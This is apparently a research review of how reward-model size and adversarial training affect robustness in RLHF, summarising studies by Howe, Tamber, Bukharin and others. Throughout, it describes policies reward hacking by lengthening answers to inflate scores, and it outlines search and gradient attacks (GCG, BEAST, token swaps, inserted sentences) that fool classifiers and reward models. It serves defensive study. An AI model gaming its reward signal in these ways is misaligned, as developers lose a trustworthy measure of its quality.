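Scoring a policy against an answer key is a more independent check, because an answer key has none of a reward model's biases. *Nemotron-Cascade* trains the same 7-billion-parameter policy with each of four reward models, which have 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. All four are built on Qwen2.5 and trained on the same 82,000 pairs. The policy trained with the 72-billion-parameter reward model scored about 3 points higher on the 2025 AIME mathematics contest than the policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter one. On programming tests, the choice of reward model changed the score by less than 1 point.

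The advantage in mathematics is small, about one problem in 30. It is also a side effect, because the prompts for this stage of training excluded mathematics. A better reward model seems to have either interfered less with the policy's existing mathematical ability or helped the policy use it.

The training curves show more directly how the smaller reward model failed. With the 7-billion-parameter model, scores rose largely because answers got longer, while answer length stayed much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter model. The policy trained with the smaller model also lost much of its apparent progress on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark, after an adjustment for style. ArenaHard uses a language model as judge, so the same objection applies to it as to a gold reward model, but answer length can be measured without a judge.

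Changes to the training procedure partly made up for the smaller reward model's weakness. Nemotron-Cascade averaged the loss over each answer before combining answers, and compressed extreme reward scores into the range from −1 to 1. These changes extended stable training with the 7-billion-parameter reward model from 350 to 950 steps. The ArenaHard score rose from 46.6 to 50.8, but accuracy on the 2025 AIME mathematics contest did not improve (52.6% before, 51.2% after). With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, a different policy trained stably without these measures or a KL penalty.

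*Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) compares reward models with 9 and 32 billion parameters trained on the same data. Policies trained with the larger one did consistently better on two mathematics tests, a set of graduate-level science questions and a programming benchmark. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test with an answer key, the policy trained with the larger reward model started with a higher score but lost more as the number of answers sampled per prompt during training increased. On AlignBench, which measures general chat quality, the smaller reward model produced clearly better results. The paper suggests that the larger one may have overfitted noise in the human preferences. If so, it used its extra capacity to reproduce the raters' inconsistencies, an effect that would not appear in experiments where a gold reward model always gives the same label.

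## Adversarial training at different sizes

Most of the models tested so far had only ordinary training. Developers can also train a model on examples built to fool it, as Zhao and colleagues did with near-empty answers for generative reward models. This adversarial training could make size matter more, because a larger model might generalise from examples that a smaller one only memorises. The broadest measurements of this come from classifiers, which sort texts into categories and, like scalar reward models, have a small output layer on top of a pretrained language model.

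### Classifiers with ordinary training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, built classifiers from ten Pythia models (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and from Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 14 billion). The Pythia models share an architecture and pretraining data, so comparing them isolates the effect of size better than comparing released reward models does. Each classifier learned one task from 20,000 examples. The tasks included detecting spam, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, comparing the lengths of two words, and choosing the more helpful or more harmless of two chatbot conversations.

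Each attack added a short string to the end of the text and succeeded if it flipped a correct verdict. The main attack, GCG, uses gradients to improve ten tokens step by step, much as HotFlip does. Another, BEAST, builds a 25-token string one token at a time, without gradients.

Larger classifiers were not consistently more robust. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded against the smallest Pythia model almost every time and against the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, increasing model size from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters made the attack more successful, and on word lengths, size made no difference. Among the Qwen2.5 models, size helped somewhat on film reviews and harmlessness, but it didn't help on spam and had no clear benefit on helpfulness.

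Howe and colleagues also attacked Qwen2.5 chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests, and found that robustness rose steadily with size. They attribute the difference from the classifiers to the chatbots' safety training, which may help larger models more. But the chatbots also had a different task, so this comparison alone can't confirm the explanation.

### Fewer examples but more computing

In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 texts, added the results to a pool, and trained the classifier on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary texts. The attacks always targeted the current version of the classifier and grew stronger over the rounds. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% at every size. Accuracy on ordinary texts usually held steady or improved.

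Larger classifiers needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but more total compute. A model with ten times as many parameters takes about ten times as much compute to train on each example, so it would have to reach that level in a tenth of the rounds to use no more compute than the smaller model.

Howe and colleagues found that classifiers of all sizes improved at similar rates. Large models that began with an advantage kept it but didn't extend it. Much of the saving in examples may therefore come from a head start rather than from learning faster from each example. Ordinary training provides that head start on some tasks but not on others.

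### Attacks absent from training

A defence is more useful if it also works against attacks the developer didn't anticipate. Howe and colleagues tested several changes of attack, and larger model size helped with only one.

| Attack used in training | Attack used in the test | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, string at the end | BEAST, string at the end | All sizes became more robust, with no advantage for large models |
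| Random tokens at the end | GCG, string at the end | Small models gained more |
| GCG, string at the end | GCG, string 90% of the way through | Large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving |
| GCG, string at the end | GCG, string at the start | No size gained reliable protection |

Larger models generalised better when the adversarial string moved a short distance, but not when the string moved to the start. The smallest Qwen2.5 classifier failed to generalise even to the short move on harmlessness, although it did on spam. The minimum size for this generalisation seems to depend on how hard the task is.

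### Computing costs for attack and defence

Howe and colleagues also compared the computing spent on adversarial training with the computing an attacker needs per text to reach a 2% success rate. The relationship was roughly a power law:

attack compute = c · (defence compute)^s

At every size studied, s was below 1. If s were 0.5, doubling the defence compute would increase the compute needed for an attack by only 41%, so an attacker who also doubled their compute would gain an advantage. But the curves shifted in the defender's favour as the models grew. Howe and colleagues suggest that, if this continues, sufficiently large models could eventually take more compute to attack than to defend.

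Part of that shift would appear even if size gave no extra robustness. Suppose two models take the same number of attack steps to break after the same number of training rounds, but each step of training or attack uses four times as much compute on the larger one. With equal defence compute, the larger model gets a quarter as much training. At s = 0.5, this halves the number of attack steps needed, but each uses four times the compute, so attacking the larger model takes twice as much compute overall.

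Some of the advantage seems real for Pythia, because larger classifiers needed more attack steps even before adversarial training. Qwen2.5 classifiers of different sizes needed similar numbers of steps. The prediction that defence will eventually win therefore extrapolates well beyond the evidence, especially for newer models.

### From classifiers to reward models

The helpfulness and harmlessness tasks are closest to reward modelling because they use the kind of human comparisons that developers train reward models on. If the results depend mainly on the pretrained network, larger reward models should also need fewer adversarial examples. That seems fairly likely where they start out more robust.

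It is less clear whether the results on new attacks carry over to scalar reward models. The classifiers read both conversations together, followed by the attack string, which tests whether stray text disturbs a comparison. A scalar reward model scores each answer separately, so an attack has to raise one answer's score. A policy can also change every word of its answer, which differs much more from the training attacks than moving ten tokens to the start of the text does.

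The helpfulness and harmlessness tasks were also hard, and no model reached 75% accuracy on either. When Howe and colleagues compared undefended models, they used two GCG steps on these tasks and ten on spam and film reviews. A weak attack can flip many correct verdicts if the classifier is barely confident in them, so differences in confidence may matter as much as resistance to strange text.

The comparison of attack and defense compute carries over least well, because it assumes that the attacker and the defender each supply their own. In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies both. Training the policy for longer improves it but also attacks the reward model for longer, so a developer wants a reward model that remains reliable even when the attack uses a lot of compute.

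### Penalising edits that raise the score

Tamber and colleagues trained reward models adversarially. One of their methods makes a single edit to each response in the training data and adds a penalty if the edit raises the score:

penalty = w · max(0, r(x, y′) − r(x, y))²

Here y is the original response to prompt x, y′ is the edited response, and w sets the strength of the penalty. If an edit raises the score from 2.0 to 2.5, the penalty is 0.25w. If it lowers the score to 1.5, there is no penalty, so the model can still score a response lower for typing errors. The paraphrase penalty of Wu and colleagues applies to changes in either direction.

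A penalty on single edits should reduce a search attack's average gain per step and so lengthen the search, even though training never includes a full search. Tamber and colleagues used this penalty with letter and word edits, gradient-guided swaps and inserted sentences.

Another method changes the tokens' embeddings instead of the text. It starts with a small random change δ, adjusts it by one gradient step to increase the Bradley-Terry loss L, and trains on both versions:

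Loss = L(e) + L(e + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here e is the original embeddings and ε limits the size of the change. The altered embeddings usually don't match any real token. This makes a harmful change easy to find, but replacing a real token changes the embeddings much more than these small changes do.

The table shows the results for reward models with 3 billion parameters, trained at medium strength. It gives the attack success rate, followed by the mean number of steps for the search attacks.

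| Adversarial training | Letter and word edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Language-model-guided swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| Letter and word edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
| Changed embeddings | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% |
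| Inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
| All four combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

Combined training cut the success rate of letter and word edits from 93.3% to 62.7%, but that of language-model-guided swaps only from 99.3% to 97.0%. By the rule of thumb for search budgets, an attacker would need to try about 2.7 times as many candidates to offset this for letter and word edits, and about 1.4 times as many for language-model-guided swaps. The effect on language-model-guided swaps may be small partly because some of them improve the response.

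Stronger adversarial training can reduce attack success further. Raising the weight on gradient-guided swaps alone cut the success rates of the three search attacks to 30.3%, 42.0% and 89.7%, all lower than with the combined method at medium strength. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 65.3% to 64.6%. However, inserted sentences still raised the score in 1.04% of cases, compared with 0.03% for the combined method.

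### Inserted text

Defences against swaps do little against inserted sentences. Tamber and colleagues found that training on gradient-guided swaps at medium strength reduced the success rate of insertions only from 2.33% to 2.04%. Changing the embeddings raised that rate to about 4% at two of the three strengths they tried.

A likely reason is that these methods train on different kinds of change. Letter edits and token swaps damage the existing text, so a reward model can learn not to reward damage. An inserted sentence can be fluent and leave the rest of the answer intact. To penalise it, the model has to detect that it doesn't belong, and the other training examples don't train it to do that.

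Protection carried over somewhat better in the other direction. Training on inserted sentences cut the success rate of letter and word edits from 93.3% to 85.0%. But the same training made rerankers, models that sort search results, slightly easier to fool with such edits. A developer can't assume that a defence against one attack will work against another, or that it will have the same side effects in a different kind of model.

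Ordinary training data can have as large an effect as these defences. The 3-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model had no known adversarial training, yet it resisted letter and word edits, and swaps guided by a language model, better than the model with combined training. It did worse against gradient-guided swaps and inserted sentences. If both models were tested on the same prompts, a large, well-curated set of comparisons gave about as much protection against search as medium-strength adversarial training.

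### Policies trained with hardened reward models

Tamber and colleagues used combined training on reward models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, then used each to train a policy of the same size. For comparison, they also trained policies with ordinary reward models. They rescaled all the reward models' scores to the same average and spread, so that no policy was pushed harder simply because its reward model gave larger scores.

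At both sizes, policies trained with the hardened reward models tended to drift less from the starting model, measured by KL divergence per token. Drift was lowest with the strongest adversarial training. Less drift could mean that the policies exploited the reward model less, but it could also mean that they learned less.

For the 8-billion-parameter policies, Gemini 3 Flash compared answers to 1,774 prompts from two chat benchmarks, judging each pair in both orders. The table shows the shares of wins, ties and losses at two strengths of the KL penalty.

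| Policy compared with its rival | Weaker KL penalty (0.01) | Stronger KL penalty (0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model vs. starting model | 55.5 / 5.3 / 39.2 | 52.5 / 7.3 / 40.3 |
| Medium-strength hardening vs. ordinary reward model | 46.3 / 11.1 / 42.6 | 46.1 / 14.0 / 39.9 |
| High-strength hardening vs. ordinary reward model | 46.5 / 11.0 / 42.5 | 45.8 / 15.3 / 38.9 |

The hardened reward models produced slightly better policies. The judge preferred these policies in 52–54% of cases, excluding ties. This advantage is statistically significant, but the differences between medium and high strength are not.

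Higher accuracy doesn't seem to explain the improvement. The high-strength reward model scored the same on RewardBench 2 as the ordinary one and had a slightly worse loss on held-out pairs. Tamber and colleagues conclude that robustness itself helped.

The results give less support to the paper's claim that the hardened models reduced reward hacking. A weaker KL penalty lets the policy drift further, so an exploitable reward model should do more harm there. But the policy trained with the ordinary reward model did better against the starting model under the weaker penalty than under the stronger one, and the hardened models' advantage was no larger. The runs may not have gone far enough for serious overoptimisation. A language-model judge could also have missed some overoptimisation, especially if the judge shared the reward model's biases.

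Medium-strength combined training lowered the 3-billion-parameter reward model's average accuracy on two benchmarks from 63.3% to 62.9%, but raised the 8-billion-parameter model's from 66.9% to 67.8%. A larger model might have more capacity to learn the defence without losing accuracy on ordinary answers. However, differences of a point or less could easily be due to chance.

### Retraining on an attacking policy's answers

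Bukharin and colleagues used answers from their attacking policy, Adv-RM, as training data. They paired each successful attack with an above-average ordinary answer to the same prompt and labelled the attack as rejected. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons and trained a new reward model from scratch. In the next round, they attacked the new model and added the answers that fooled it.

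After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded against the 8-billion-parameter reward models. This is a stronger result than the partial protection against search attacks, since the attacking policy could adapt to the new reward model. But each attack used the same method, which misses answers that both of its reward models overrate. Bukharin and colleagues also didn't test the retrained models against standard search attacks such as letter edits.

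Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the resulting policies worse. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks were too similar to one another, so the reward model overfitted to them. The retrained model's RewardBench score rose from 83.3% to 84.0%.

Retraining also made policy training more stable. With real preference data, policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. In a separate experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, the policy's best gold score rose only slightly, and the main benefit was that the score fell less after its peak. A developer who already stops training at the peak would gain little, but the peak is hard to find.

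A method that takes less compute also worked quite well. It adds comparisons with responses taken from other prompts, so it doesn't need an attack to find them. Policies trained this way were less stable than those trained with Adv-RM, but the two methods can be combined.

The whole Adv-RM procedure used 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training of a reward model and policy. Each round used as many GPU hours as a complete ordinary run, and a larger reward model would require more.

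Unreliable labels could also be a problem at larger sizes. Bukharin and colleagues retrained only 8-billion-parameter reward models, not the larger ones they had attacked. In about a fifth of the pairs for the 340-billion-parameter target, human judges did not confirm that the attacking policy's answer was worse. Retraining that model on unchecked pairs would therefore add some unsupported labels.

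### The missing comparison across sizes

No published study seems to have adversarially trained scalar reward models across a controlled range of sizes and then attacked them all in the same way. Tamber and colleagues hardened two sizes, but report search attacks only on the hardened 3-billion-parameter model. They also changed the policy's size along with the reward model's, so their training runs can't separate the two effects. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), which compares a newer defence with Adv-RM, uses core models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

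Studies of related defences have covered more model sizes. Zhao and colleagues retrained generative reward models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, but tested them only against fixed phrases. Liu, Bo and colleagues tested final-layer edits on a wider range of sizes, but the models came from different families, and the edits are not adversarial training.

The missing experiment would repeat Tamber and colleagues' combined training and their slowest search attack on several sizes from one model series, with more than one training run per size. It would show whether larger reward models gain more from the same adversarial examples or only keep the advantage they started with. The experiment looks feasible, at least for small models. Combined training of a 3-billion-parameter reward model took about nine hours on four GPUs, and the attack took about a day on one.
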